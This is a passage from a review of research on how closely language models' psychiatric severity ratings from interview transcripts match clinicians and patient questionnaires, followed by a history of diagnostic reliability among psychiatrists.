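The anxiety items are the best evidence that missing information is not the only cause of low agreement. On the Hamilton depression scale's item for psychic anxiety (worry and tension), the five models' scores had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.37 with the clinicians' scores. Yet on the Hamilton anxiety scale's "anxious mood" item, four of the five models reached 0.66 to 0.76 with the same interviews, so the transcripts must have contained useful information about anxiety. Either the clinicians scored the psychic anxiety item by conventions that the prompt did not explain, or their scores on it were unreliable.

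The models did well at rating suicidal thoughts, where the patient's answer largely determines the score. On the Hamilton depression scale, Gemini 3 Pro's ratings of this item correlated at 0.87 with the clinicians'. The item was also among the easiest in both versions of *LLAMADRS*.

All of these models are older than the ones a clinic would probably use in late 2026. A newer model may be better at detecting weight loss or applying a rule about insomnia, but a transcript still doesn't show the patient's face.

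### Scores that are too high or too low

Whether models overrate or underrate severity seems to depend on how much the interviewer asks. They often overrate it when the interview covers every symptom, but they underrate it when the interview leaves some out, because they treat symptoms that never came up as absent.

Kim and colleagues used Korean interviews that covered every item. When a model and a psychiatrist disagreed about whether a symptom was clinically significant, the model usually gave the higher score, despite the instruction to score low when in doubt. GPT-4o scored higher in 57% of its disagreements, Gemini in 63% and Claude in 70%.

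In the study by Chen and colleagues, totals for the open interviews erred in the opposite direction and were 10.4 points too low in English, 6.9 in Korean and 4.8 in Spanish. Totals for the semi-structured interviews in English were only 1.3 points too low. A correction based on one kind of interview would therefore be wrong for another.

Kim and colleagues also had a psychiatrist review all 904 disagreements about clinical significance. The psychiatrist judged the transcript too ambiguous to settle 29% to 39% of them, depending on the model. The most common cause of clear errors was misjudging how often a symptom occurred, how long it lasted or how much it interfered with the patient's life.

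| Clear errors | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too high, all causes | 73 | 145 | 141 |
| Too high, scoring criteria misapplied | 35 | 76 | 81 |
| Too low, all causes | 78 | 68 | 96 |
| Too low, scoring criteria misapplied | 41 | 13 | 13 |
| Too low, indirect cues missed | 23 | 44 | 71 |

Claude and Gemini thus rated complaints that patients stated openly as too severe and missed distress that patients only hinted at. Lowering all their scores would reduce the first kind of error and increase the second. Each model also made a smaller number of errors specific to this setting, scoring patients too high in 7 to 12 cases because it mistook physical symptoms for psychiatric ones.

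In the review, the psychiatrist could label a disagreement as ambiguous or as a model error, but not as a mistake by the original clinician. The psychiatrist also saw the clinician's score. The counts therefore can't show how often the model was right.

If models misapply the criteria, better instructions might help. Vail and colleagues added conventions from experienced raters, such as ignoring insomnia with an obvious outside cause and distinguishing realistic self-reproach from pathological guilt. The correlation with the clinicians' Hamilton depression scores rose for all five models, most of all for DeepSeek R1 (from 0.80 to 0.88). The effect on absolute agreement was mixed:

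| Model | ICC, absolute agreement, standard prompt | With scoring conventions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Llama Scout 4 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.72 |

The conventions thus improved how the models ranked patients more reliably than they improved the level of the scores. Vail and colleagues present the conventions as a way to calibrate a model without training it, but the table supports this for only two of the five models.

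Results from the other studies are just as uneven. Kebe and colleagues reduced one model's average item error from 1.15 to 0.88 points by adding definitions and scored examples to the prompt. When the model also wrote out its reasoning, these additions reduced the error less, from 0.97 to 0.89, so reasoning helped mainly when the prompt explained little. Lenz and colleagues found that definitions of the AMDP symptoms raised the accuracy of the two best models from 70% to 72% but lowered the average across all ten models from 63% to 61%. A clinic would therefore have to test its instructions with the model it planned to use.

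### Comparisons with human agreement

Several of these studies describe their models as close to human raters. The next table shows what they compared.

| Study | Interviews | Model | Scale | Model and reference standard | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kebe and colleagues, 2025 | 236 | Qwen 2.5 72B | MADRS | ICC 0.96, averaged form | ICC 0.98 in a 2006 study |
| Kebe and colleagues, 2026 | 541 | 25 open models | MADRS | Average error 3.6 points for the best model | None on these interviews |
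| Weber and colleagues | 65 real, 61 invented | Trained German model | MADRS, 9 items | 79–88% of item scores within one point | None on these interviews |
| Chang and colleagues | 10 acted | GPT-4o | HAM-D, 21 items | ICC 0.974 with the script | ICC 0.992 with the script |
| Vail and colleagues | 204 | Five models | HAM-D without 2 items | ICC 0.74–0.80, absolute agreement | ICC of at least 0.8 required in training |
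| Chen and colleagues | 374 (English PSYCHS) | o3-mini | BPRS | Correlation 0.58; ICC 0.73, averaged form | ICC 0.70 in a 1993 study, form unknown |
| Lenz and colleagues | 3 acted | GPT-5.1, best of ten | AMDP, presence only | 72% correct | 68% correct for the average clinician |
| Kim and colleagues | 101 | GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini | 39 items, 0–3 | ICC 0.82–0.87, absolute agreement | ICC 0.91 on 30 of the patients |

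The first *LLAMADRS* paper, like the study of psychosis risk, uses the averaged form of the ICC. Its figure of 0.96 corresponds to about 0.92 for a model that works alone, which is still high. The conversion matters more for individual items such as apparent sadness, where the ICC falls from 0.83 to 0.71. The 2006 figure for human raters on this item is 0.92, but Kebe and colleagues do not say which form of the ICC the 2006 study used. If its figures are for single ratings, the model falls short of human raters by 0.21 on this item, rather than by the 0.09 implied by their table.

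The BPRS comparison has the same problem. Its only human benchmark is the 1993 study by Hafkenscheid and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues compare the model's correlation of 0.58 with a human correlation of 0.62 from that study. But the 0.62 is the correlation between the same rater's scores at two different times. Patients may have changed in between, which would lower the correlation even if the rater made no mistakes. In the newer study, the model and the clinician rated patients at the same visit.

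Benchmarks from other studies come from different patients, whose severity may vary more or less than in the sample being tested. Total scores in the first *LLAMADRS* sample varied widely, which tends to raise the ICC. Their standard deviation was roughly 12 points, assuming the model's errors were normally distributed.

Kim and colleagues offer the fairest comparison with real patients, because a second psychiatrist rated 30 of the same interviews without seeing the first psychiatrist's scores. The two psychiatrists' ICC was 0.91, slightly above the models' 0.82 to 0.87. However, the models' ICCs pool all 39 items, and some symptoms are much more common than others, so a rater could reach some agreement just by knowing which complaints are common in cancer patients. These ICCs therefore don't show how well a model distinguishes mildly distressed patients from severely distressed ones.

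Whether a model matches clinicians can also depend on whether it is compared with individual clinicians or with a group. In the AMDP study, GPT-5.1 was right on 72% of the 300 ratings when its answer was decided by a majority vote over three runs, while clinicians working alone averaged 68%. But the clinicians' most common answer was right 77% of the time, so as a group they did better than the model. GPT-5.1's accuracy is still useful to a hospital where one junior doctor does the rating.

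Lenz and colleagues also simulated using GPT-5.1 to break ties between pairs of clinicians, who disagreed on 35.5% of ratings. Choosing one of the two clinicians' answers at random was correct in 41% to 46% of these cases, depending on the interview. GPT-5.1's answer was correct in 69% for depression, 71% for mania and 52% for schizophrenia, compared with 63%, 68% and 59% for board-certified clinicians. The model did worse than these clinicians only on the schizophrenia patient, whose illness showed most in behaviour, but only three of them had rated that video.

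Treating one clinician's score as the right answer is also a problem because the model's measured error can depend on who gave the score. In the 2025 *LLAMADRS* data, the size of the model's errors on six of the ten items depended on which of the three assistants had rated the patient. For pessimistic thoughts, the difference was as large as 0.85 points, more than the model's average error on that item (0.64). The assistants saw different patients, which may explain part of this, although the analysis adjusted for education and gender. The model may also have matched one assistant's rating habits better than another's.

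To check whether the model or the clinicians were more accurate, Vail and colleagues asked an expert with 13 years of experience in reviewing ratings to rescore the interviews with the largest discrepancies. Summed over these interviews, the model's scores differed from the expert's by 22 points, and the original clinicians' scores differed from the expert's by 26. The expert therefore disagreed with the clinicians about as much as with the model. Vail and colleagues call the model "significantly closer" but report neither the number of interviews nor a statistical test.

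## Agreement with patients' own questionnaire answers

When no clinician has rated the patient, researchers usually check a model against a questionnaire the patient filled in. A questionnaire takes minutes and needs no trained staff, so researchers can label text from people who never meet a clinician. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, a review of earlier systems, describes one study that paired the text messages of 219 people with their PHQ-8 scores, and another that paired answers to open-ended questions about pregnancy with a questionnaire on postnatal depression.

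A clinic that wants a PHQ-9 score can give the patient the form, so a prediction is useful mainly where nobody has filled one in. Kiuchi, Kashihara and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal AI for Same-Session Estimation of PHQ-9 Screen-Positive Status*, want to use conversations that take place anyway, not add an interview that replaces the form. *A machine learning model using clinical notes to estimate PHQ-9 symptom severity* (2025) explores another possible use, estimating scores from old medical records. *Large language models for depression assessment from brief daily diaries* considers people whom researchers want to follow day by day, for whom repeated questionnaires have limitations.

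Some researchers also hope that a person's words contain information the questionnaire misses. Measuring agreement with the questionnaire can't test this, because a model that used such information would score lower whenever its ratings differed from the patient's answers.

### World Trade Center responders

*A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation*, by Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues, tested both ideas. The participants were 1,437 people who had responded to the attacks on the World Trade Center in 2001 and now attend a health programme at Stony Brook University. Almost 93% were men, and the average age was 58. Each participant spent about seven and a half minutes in a private room, answering on-screen questions aloud about their past, present and future and the effects of 9/11. They also completed the 17-item PCL.

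Eleven language models then estimated the PCL scores from the transcripts. GPT-5 did best in the main comparison, with a correlation of 0.44 and an average error of 7.9 points on a scale that spans 68 points. A much smaller model trained on participants' PCL scores came close, with a correlation of 0.42 and an average error of 8.0 points. Averaging the two models' estimates raised the correlation to 0.57, so the transcripts contained useful information that GPT-5's estimates had not captured.

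Kaliosis and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B to test what information a model needs to rate severity. The table shows the results when the model estimated the total score directly, without worked examples.

| Information added to the prompt | Correlation with PCL | Average error | Average error after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 11.0 | 8.4 |
| Definitions of the four symptom groups | 0.46 | 10.0 | 8.2 |
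| The PCL items | 0.45 | 10.4 | 8.3 |
| Study context, such as who took part | 0.47 | 9.7 | 8.1 |
| The interview questions | 0.41 | 12.3 | 8.4 |
| The distribution of PCL scores | 0.45 | 7.8 | 8.1 |

Definitions and study context improved the ratings slightly, while the interview questions made them worse. Telling the model how PCL scores are distributed reduced average error the most but barely changed the correlation, so it mostly corrected how high the scores were overall.

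The last column supports this. Kaliosis and colleagues rescaled the model's scores so that their average and spread matched those of the real PCL scores. After a square-root transformation, they calculated

$$y = \mu + \sigma\,\frac{m - \bar{m}}{s_m}$$

where $m$ is the model's score, $\bar{m}$ and $s_m$ are the average and standard deviation of the model's scores, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are those of the PCL. The errors then all fell between 8.1 and 8.4 points, whatever the prompt contained. A clinic could do the same only if it already knew the average and spread of PCL scores among its patients.

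Rescaling can increase error when the correlation is low. If two sets of scores have the same average and the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the root mean square error between them is $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-r)}$. Giving everyone the average score produces an error of $\sigma$, which is smaller whenever $r$ is below 0.5. The highest rescaled correlation in the main comparisons was 0.48, so by this measure the rescaled ratings were slightly worse than giving everyone the average. Rescaling also raised GPT-5's average error from 7.9 to 8.5 points. When the correlation is weak, keeping scores close to the average reduces error, but such scores rarely identify anyone as severely ill, which is partly why Kaliosis and colleagues rescaled the scores.

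More reasoning clearly helped one model, OpenAI's o3-mini. At the highest of three settings for reasoning effort, its correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.42 and its average error fell from 9.6 to 8.2 points. GPT-5's smaller gains, from 0.44 to 0.45 in correlation and from 8.2 to 7.7 points in error, could be due to chance. Telling models without such a setting to think step by step had mixed effects.

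Llama did better when it estimated the total score directly than when it scored the four symptom groups and added them up. Kebe and colleagues found the opposite in MADRS interviews, which cover every symptom. A responder who talks freely for seven minutes may never mention sleep or avoidance, so a model that scores each group separately has to guess more often.

### Two raters who agreed with each other

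Kaliosis and colleagues also obtained human ratings for 187 of the transcripts. The two raters, whom they call experts, were graduate students in clinical psychology who worked under a licensed psychologist. The students practised on 70 other interviews, seeing the participant's PCL score after each one, and then rated the 187 transcripts independently. They met after every 50 to discuss their differences but did not change any scores.

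The two students agreed almost perfectly with each other (intraclass correlation 0.96), but their ratings correlated only 0.44 with the PCL. On the same transcripts, the correlation with the PCL was 0.45 for the small trained model, 0.53 for Llama and 0.59 for GPT-5. The students' ratings accounted for about 19% of the variance in PCL scores, and GPT-5's for about 35%. GPT-5's lead over the students is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001), while Llama's is borderline (p = 0.049).

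The students agreed with each other, so careless or random rating can't explain their low correlation with participants' questionnaire answers. They must have responded to the same things in the transcripts, which were only loosely related to how participants had filled in the form. Their shared practice and regular discussions probably made their rating habits more alike, which would raise their agreement whether or not the habits were good.

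GPT-5 may be better at this task than the students. It had the same transcripts, and the students also had 70 practice cases with the answers. However, two graduate students are a small sample of human raters, and an experienced clinician who could ask follow-up questions might do much better. The comparison also slightly favours the models, because Kaliosis and colleagues included only those that had done best on the full sample.

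Alternatively, the students may have been measuring something different from what the PCL measures. They had formal training in the diagnostic criteria for PTSD, so they may have discounted general unhappiness that participants included in their PCL answers. The practice round should have at least partly corrected this, because it showed them how their ratings differed from the PCL.

The students may also have been right about some participants when the PCL was wrong. Suppose a retired firefighter describes frequent nightmares on camera but marks them as a minor problem on the form. A student who rates him as severely ill would score as less accurate than a model that predicts he will play down his symptoms. A higher correlation with self-report would then reflect better prediction of how people fill in forms.

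A separate check shows how hard it is to judge severity from these transcripts. Three graduate students reviewed 359 claims in Llama's explanations of its ratings of 50 transcripts. By majority vote, they found that 95% of the claims were supported by the participant's words and that 89% of the inferences were correct. But when they judged whether the model had rated severity too high or too low, their agreement with one another was close to chance (0.04 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and Kaliosis and colleagues dropped the question.

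### Later health spending and other conditions

To find out whether the ratings reflect more than questionnaire answers, Kaliosis and colleagues compared them with participants' medical records. GPT-5's ratings correlated at 0.27 with the cost of participants' mental health care about a year later. The group with the highest ratings accounted for about half of all spending.

The PCL itself might predict spending, so the correlations that control for the PCL score are more informative. These were 0.28 with current spending, 0.09 with spending a year later and 0.13 with the participant's next PCL score. All three are statistically significant, but the last two account for less than 1% and less than 2% of the variation that the PCL left unexplained.

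The result for current spending is larger, but it may arise because participants who mention a therapist or a prescription reveal that they are receiving care, and the model rates them as more severely ill for that reason. Any second imperfect measure of PTSD would also be likely to add some information to the first, even another PCL filled in a week later. The results therefore suggest that the PCL misses some relevant information, but they don't show that GPT-5's ratings are more accurate.

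The ratings were only moderately specific to PTSD. GPT-5 distinguished participants with a recorded PTSD diagnosis from the others with an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.69 for depression and 0.64 for anxiety. Its ratings were almost uncorrelated with alcohol problems (0.005). Among 705 participants who also completed a questionnaire on negative emotions, model ratings correlated at 0.63 with the PCL and 0.38 with negative emotions. The ratings thus reflect more than general distress, although they would also be somewhat useful for finding people with depression.

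Kaliosis and colleagues report these tests only for the models. Running the same tests on the students' ratings could help explain the disagreement. If the students' ratings matched recorded diagnoses or later spending better than GPT-5's did, the PCL would look like a poor target. If the students' ratings matched these outcomes less well too, the students probably just misjudged the transcripts.

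### Predicting the PHQ-8 from DAIC-WOZ

Researchers who use the DAIC-WOZ interviews often compete for the smallest average error in predicting PHQ-8 scores. *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model* (Lee, Han and Woo, 2026) reports an error of 2.91 points on 46 test interviews, compared with 3.46 for the best earlier text-based system it cites.

In Lee and colleagues' method, Llama 3.1 70B answers 23 questions about each interview on a scale from 0 to 10. Eight questions cover the PHQ-8 symptoms, five cover language, such as how negative the participant sounds, and ten cover habits of thought, such as expecting the worst. A linear regression converts the answers into a PHQ-8 score. They fitted the regression to the questionnaire scores of 140 other participants, so the method is not zero-shot. The fitting sets the overall level of the scores, and that level varied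 greatly among Lin's raters on the same interviews.

Lee and colleagues do not report the error of a rule that assigns everyone the average score, but they did repeat the procedure with irrelevant questions on topics such as politics, music and food. A regression on uninformative variables predicts scores close to the average, so its error is a reasonable substitute, though probably slightly too high because the regression also fits some noise.

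| Questions the model answered | Error on 46 DAIC-WOZ interviews | Error on 86 E-DAIC interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ten irrelevant questions | 5.12 | 5.45 |
| One question about the severity of depression | 3.51 | 3.87 |
| All 23 questions | 2.91 | 2.86 |

The interviews clearly help, and a single question about severity gives 73% of the improvement on the first set and 61% on the second. The other questions add a smaller but useful amount. The model's lead over earlier systems is less certain. When Lee and colleagues had the model reword the prompt, the error on the 46 interviews rose to 3.22, and when they let its answers vary at random, ten runs gave errors from 2.85 to 3.45.

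An average error of 2.91 points still leaves many people on the wrong side of the threshold of 10. If the errors follow a normal curve centred on zero, about one in five people with a PHQ-8 score of 7 would get a predicted score of 10 or more. Part of the model's accuracy may come from the interviewer's questions, since it received the whole conversation, including Ellie's questions about past diagnoses.

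Some researchers predict the score for each symptom instead of the total. *Leveraging large language models for automated depression screening* (Teferra, Perivolaris and colleagues) found that GPT-4o was the most accurate of several models on the PHQ-8 items, with an average accuracy of 75.9%. This is impressive only if it is well above the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer to each item.

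### What the interview adds

A baseline can also use facts that a clinic already has, as in a study that Kiuchi and colleagues published in October 2026 after preregistering their main analysis. Counsellors in Japan held half-hour video interviews with 83 adults and 20 young people aged 11 to 17, who had all completed the PHQ-9 beforehand. Software extracted features from the participants' voices, faces and words, and a statistical model used them to predict who had scored 10 or more.

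The simplest baseline used only whether the participant was an adult or a child. This was informative because 9 of the 20 children (45%) had screened positive, compared with 15 of the 83 adults (18%). The table gives the AUC and the average precision, which is high when the people ranked at the top had screened positive. A random ranking would have an average precision of about 0.23, the share of positives in the sample.

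| Information used | Average precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Adult or child | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Adult or child, plus interview features | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| The same, plus a more complex summary of the features | 0.28 | 0.55 |

Adding half an hour of interview data thus made the average results slightly worse. With only 24 positives, the differences from the baseline could be due to chance, so the study does not show that the interviews were useless. But among the adults alone, the interview features reached an AUC of 0.51, close to guessing. The predicted probabilities were also unreliable. Even after recalibration, the calibration slope was about 0.10 instead of the ideal 1, which means the model greatly exaggerated the differences in risk between participants.

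These results do not apply directly to large language models. Kiuchi and colleagues did not use a language model as a rater, and they reduced each participant's words to a single number. They also interviewed participants about happy, sad and angry experiences and daily life rather than a list of symptoms. The baseline is still worth copying, because a transcript often reveals someone's age, sex and job, and a model could use these facts to predict a questionnaire score without recognising any symptoms.

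Primary care notes also seem to be a weak basis for estimating severity. Li and colleagues report that McCoy, Castro and Perlis (2025) achieved "only modest performance" when they used GPT-4o to estimate depression severity from such notes. Li and colleagues suggest that the notes contained too little about psychiatric symptoms. Their own results with psychiatrists' notes fit this explanation, since GPT-4o agreed much more closely with psychiatrists who read the same notes when the notes had at least 1,007 words (weighted kappa 0.92) than when they were shorter (0.72). Questionnaire answers are even harder to estimate from notes than psychiatrists' ratings are, because patients may report symptoms that they never mentioned to their doctor.

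### Where questionnaires go wrong

A patient's own score can differ considerably from a psychiatrist's. *Deep learning for detecting depression in individuals with and without alexithymia* (Lam, Xian and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.56 between the two in 261 adults in Hong Kong. The scales and the condition differ from those in the PTSD study, but the result suggests that even a psychiatrist who has asked about every symptom may not come much closer to the patient's own account than GPT-5 did, at 0.59.

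Some patients hide their symptoms, perhaps because they fear for their jobs or do not want treatment. This lowers their questionnaire scores, but it can also affect what they say or write, so text helps detect hidden symptoms only when patients reveal more in conversation than on a form.

Other patients answer honestly but have limited insight into their condition. Someone with severe depression may insist that nothing is wrong, or that they are being punished rather than ill. This denial raises their Hamilton score, but on a questionnaire they may mark every symptom as absent and score 0.

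People with alexithymia have difficulty identifying and describing their feelings. Lam and colleagues tested how this affects a seven-item depression questionnaire, using a psychiatrist's Hamilton ratings as the reference standard. They also trained eight small language models of the BERT family on transcripts of the psychiatrist's interviews. Unlike chatbots, these models sort text into categories instead of writing answers.

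| Group | People | AUC of the questionnaire | AUC of the eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alexithymia | 108 | 0.78 | 0.77–0.88 |
| Possible alexithymia | 56 | 0.83 | 0.70–0.81 |
| Alexithymia | 50 | 0.35 | 0.79–0.96 |

An AUC of 0.35 means that, within the alexithymia group, people whom the psychiatrist considered depressed tended to score lower on the questionnaire than the others. The two methods differed in which people they classified as depressed. Under-reporting alone does not explain this, because the questionnaire classified 39 of the 50 as depressed and the psychiatrist 35.

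This result is striking, but the psychiatrist judged only 15 people in the group not to be depressed, and a rough 95% interval for the AUC is 0.2 to 0.5. In the group with possible alexithymia, the questionnaire did better than all eight models, so its accuracy did not decline steadily as alexithymia increased. The models also had an advantage because they worked from the same interviews that the psychiatrist used to produce the label. A model rating an ordinary conversation with someone who struggles to describe feelings might do no better than the questionnaire.

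Physical illness can raise the score of a patient who isn't depressed. Suppose a patient having chemotherapy sleeps badly, feels exhausted and has no appetite nearly every day, and has trouble concentrating on several days. These symptoms add up to 10 points on the PHQ-8, a positive screen, even if the patient's mood is normal. The form has no place to record the cause. A transcript may include it, so a model that correctly attributes the tiredness to chemotherapy could give a lower score and appear wrong when compared with the questionnaire.

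Questionnaire scores and ratings from text can also disagree because they cover different periods. The PHQ-8 and the PCL ask only about recent weeks, but people asked about their lives talk about years. A responder may describe in detail the nightmares he had in 2002 and no longer has. A model that treats them as current is wrong. But if someone had a very bad month that ended three weeks ago, a low PHQ-8 score is correct for the two weeks it covers and misleading as a summary of how the person has been.

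The PHQ-8 measures only how often a symptom occurs, so mild sadness nearly every day scores 3 points, while three days of despair score 1. If a model rates the despair as more serious, its rating will differ from the questionnaire score, though many clinicians would agree with the model.

### Symptoms the patient knows best

The questionnaire is still a reasonable label for symptoms that clinicians can't observe directly. A clinician can see that a patient is restless, but rates insomnia, tiredness, appetite and loss of interest mostly from the patient's answers. If a model disagrees with the questionnaire on one of these four symptoms, the model is probably wrong, unless the patient is concealing something or has misremembered.

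Errors on individual items fit this view. *EmoTrack* (2026), a system trained to predict the PHQ-8, underrated tiredness by an average of 0.46 points and sleep problems by 0.34 points in 35 DAIC-WOZ participants, on items scored from 0 to 3. Its average error regardless of direction was largest for sleep (0.75) and smallest for loss of interest (0.47). Participants may have reported poor sleep on the questionnaire without mentioning it to Ellie.

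*EmoTrack* overrated the item on slowed or restless movement by 0.46 points, and Lee and colleagues found no significant correlation between their model's answers and participants' own for the same item. The patient may not be the best judge of this item either, since it concerns movement or speech that other people could have noticed. A disagreement about sleep is therefore stronger evidence against the model than a disagreement about restlessness, although both count equally in the total score.

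## How far clinicians agree with each other

Clinicians' ratings also contain errors, and two clinicians can reach different conclusions about the same patient. The best-known evidence concerns diagnoses, but much of it also matters for severity scores.

### Eight patients on videotape

*Evaluation of Clinical Phenomena in Psychiatry* cites mid-twentieth-century first-admission rates for schizophrenia that were about 50% higher in the United States than in England and Wales. For manic-depressive psychosis, the rate in England and Wales was nine times the American rate. These gaps may reflect differences in the patients or in how psychiatrists diagnosed them.

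Kendell and colleagues (1971) showed videotaped interviews with three American and five English patients to large audiences of psychiatrists in the eastern United States and the British Isles. The two groups disagreed sharply about some of the patients. The Americans often diagnosed schizophrenia where the British diagnosed depression, mania, neurosis or personality disorder. Everyone had watched the same tapes, so the disagreement must have come from the psychiatrists.

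Psychiatrists within one country disagreed as well. In *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (Beck, Ward and colleagues, 1962), pairs of psychiatrists independently examined 153 patients. The pairs agreed on the specific diagnosis for 54% of patients, and for 81% when both felt certain.

Spitzer and Fleiss (1974), in *A Re-analysis of the Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis*, used kappa to measure agreement in earlier studies of psychiatric diagnosis. They regarded only values above 0.7 as satisfactory, but found 0.57 for schizophrenia and 0.41 for mood disorders. They warned that an unreliable system of diagnosis must also be invalid, because if two psychiatrists give one patient incompatible diagnoses, at least one of them is wrong. Two psychiatrists can also agree and both be wrong, so reliability does not guarantee validity.

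### Explicit criteria and fixed questions

Psychiatrists responded by writing down what each diagnosis requires. A group at Washington University in St. Louis published criteria for 14 conditions in 1972. According to the university's *Feighner Criteria for Psychiatric Diagnosis*, these developed into the Research Diagnostic Criteria and then shaped the DSM-III, the American diagnostic manual of 1980. Researchers also developed structured interviews, which set the questions as well as the criteria. Using one of these interviews, Segal, Hersen and colleagues (1993) found a kappa of 0.70 for major depression in older patients, even though the clinicians were relatively inexperienced.

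The DSM-III field trials reported an overall kappa of 0.72, but many of the diagnoses had fewer than six patients each, and for a third of the patients, both clinicians rated the same interview. Many psychiatrists nonetheless considered the problem of diagnostic agreement largely solved.

Structured interviews can give different diagnoses when repeated. *Test-Retest Reliability of Standardized Diagnostic Interviews for Common Adult Psychiatric Disorders* (Weiyi Xie and colleagues, 2026) pooled 46 studies that repeated an interview, typically after 7 to 14 days. The average kappa was 0.65 for mental disorders and 0.72 for substance use disorders, according to HealthDay's *Diagnostic Interviews May Not Be Reliable for Behavioral Health Diagnoses*. Epocrates, a medical reference service, puts kappa for depressive disorders in the low to mid 0.60s.

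Most clinicians do not use structured interviews in their daily work. Rocha Neto, Telles-Correia and colleagues (2024) note in *Non-Standard Diagnostic Assessment reliability in psychiatry* that researchers have seldom tested how far clinicians agree without such interviews since the 1970s. The DSM-5 field trials are the main exception.

### The DSM-5 field trials

*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) reports results from 11 academic centres. Each patient saw two randomly assigned clinicians who did not know the patient's previous diagnoses. The clinicians interviewed patients in their usual way, then completed a computerised checklist of the diagnostic criteria. Unlike many earlier trials, these did not exclude patients with several disorders or an unclear clinical picture.

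The table compares the results with older ones, which Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, collected.

| Diagnosis | Spitzer and Fleiss, 1974 | DSM-III trials, 1980 | DSM-5 trials, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Major depression | 0.41 (all mood disorders) | 0.83 (all mood disorders) | 0.28 |
| Bipolar I disorder | as above | as above | 0.56 |
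| Anxiety | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.20 (generalised anxiety) |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | – | – | 0.67 |

A kappa of 0.28 for major depression is very low. If both clinicians give the diagnosis to a share $p$ of patients, the chance that the second clinician confirms a diagnosis made by the first is

$$p + \kappa(1-p)$$

On average, about 30% of patients at the four adult centres that tested major depression had the diagnosis. With $p = 0.30$ and a kappa of 0.28, the second clinician would confirm only half of the first one's diagnoses. At the same prevalence, the second clinician would confirm 77% of post-traumatic stress diagnoses, because the kappa for that disorder is higher.

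The criteria for major depression had not changed since the previous edition of the manual, so new wording cannot explain the result. Regier and colleagues point to patients with several disorders. Suppose a veteran has nightmares, low mood, constant worry and a drinking problem. One clinician diagnoses post-traumatic stress, depression, generalised anxiety and alcohol use disorder, while another thinks that post-traumatic stress accounts for everything. They agree on post-traumatic stress and disagree on the other three diagnoses. This explanation fits the pattern in the table, but agreement also varied widely between centres. Kappa for major depression ranged from 0.13 in San Antonio to 0.42 in Los Angeles, and for bipolar I disorder it was 0.27 in San Antonio and 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic.

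### How much agreement is enough

The dispute over these figures began in January 2012, before anyone had seen them. The statistician Helena Kraemer and several leaders of the DSM-5 project argued that psychiatrists' usual standards for kappa were unrealistically high, and that values from 0.2 to 0.4 should count as acceptable. They cited repeat assessments in other areas of medicine, such as diagnoses of anaemia from the lining of the eyelid.

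*Standards for DSM-5 Reliability* (2012), a letter to the journal that had published the proposal, pointed out that psychiatric researchers had traditionally considered reliability below 0.4 poor. A response in *Psychiatric Times* called the proposal a "drastic lowering of the bar" that would take psychiatry back more than 30 years.

Regier and colleagues called values from 0.20 to 0.39 "questionable", from 0.40 to 0.59 "good" and from 0.60 to 0.79 "very good". Ten of the 15 adult diagnoses with precise enough estimates were good or very good by these labels. David Kupfer, who led the DSM-5 task force, stressed this success in Psychiatric News (2012). Only major neurocognitive disorder (dementia), at 0.78, would meet the standard of 0.7 that Spitzer and Fleiss had used.

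Kraemer reasonably argued that older trials, with selected patients and highly trained clinicians, had created unrealistic expectations of agreement. But a diagnosis that a second clinician would confirm only half the time is no more dependable because agreement on other medical judgements is also low. Regier and colleagues acknowledge that one assessment may not be enough for some diagnoses with a kappa below 0.60. This limitation applies to studies that use one clinician's diagnosis of depression as the reference standard.

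### From diagnoses to severity scores

Clinicians who often disagree on a diagnosis may agree more closely on severity. Suppose one clinician counts five symptoms of depression in a patient and another counts four. They nearly agree on how ill the patient is, but only the first can diagnose major depression, which requires at least five symptoms.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. If two clinicians' severity scores follow a normal distribution with correlation $r$, and each clinician diagnoses the more severe half of the patients, then

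$$\kappa = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r$$

When clinicians' severity scores correlate at 0.80, applying a threshold to turn them into diagnoses gives a kappa of only 0.59. The kappa of 0.28 for depression corresponds to a correlation of 0.43 between severity scores, so the threshold alone cannot explain the low agreement.

Trained raters tend to agree much more closely than this on depression scales. In the studies behind the human benchmarks, agreement between trained raters was 0.98 (ICC) on the MADRS and 0.992 on the Hamilton scale, the latter with acted patients.

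Individual items are less reliable than totals, because a rater who scores one item too high may score another too low. The experts who agreed closely on Hamilton totals reached only 0.64 on the item for slowed speech and movement. A disagreement between a model and one clinician about a single item is therefore weaker evidence against the model than a similar disagreement about the total.

For the BPRS, Chen and colleagues cite human reliability figures only from a 1993 study by Hafkenscheid and colleagues. That study found an ICC of 0.70 between raters, well below the figures for the depression scales, and agreement within one point was below 0.75 on three items. It also found a correlation of 0.62 between one rater's scores at two different times. A correlation is not strictly comparable with an ICC, but this one suggests that a second assessment at another time can reduce agreement at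 least as much as a second rater.

*Reliability and convergent validity of the Japanese version of the Adult ADHD Investigator Symptom Rating Scale* (2026) tested a severity scale for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Reliability was 0.96 between raters, but only 0.77 when the assessment was repeated and 0.76 for one rater's repeated scores. The 0.96 seems to be for an average of several raters, which would raise it and widen the gap.

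### One interview or two

Two clinicians who rate the same recording hear the same answers, but separate interviews can differ in ways that lower agreement. One clinician may ask about sleep and the other may not, the patient may trust one more than the other, or the patient may have had a bad night before the second interview.

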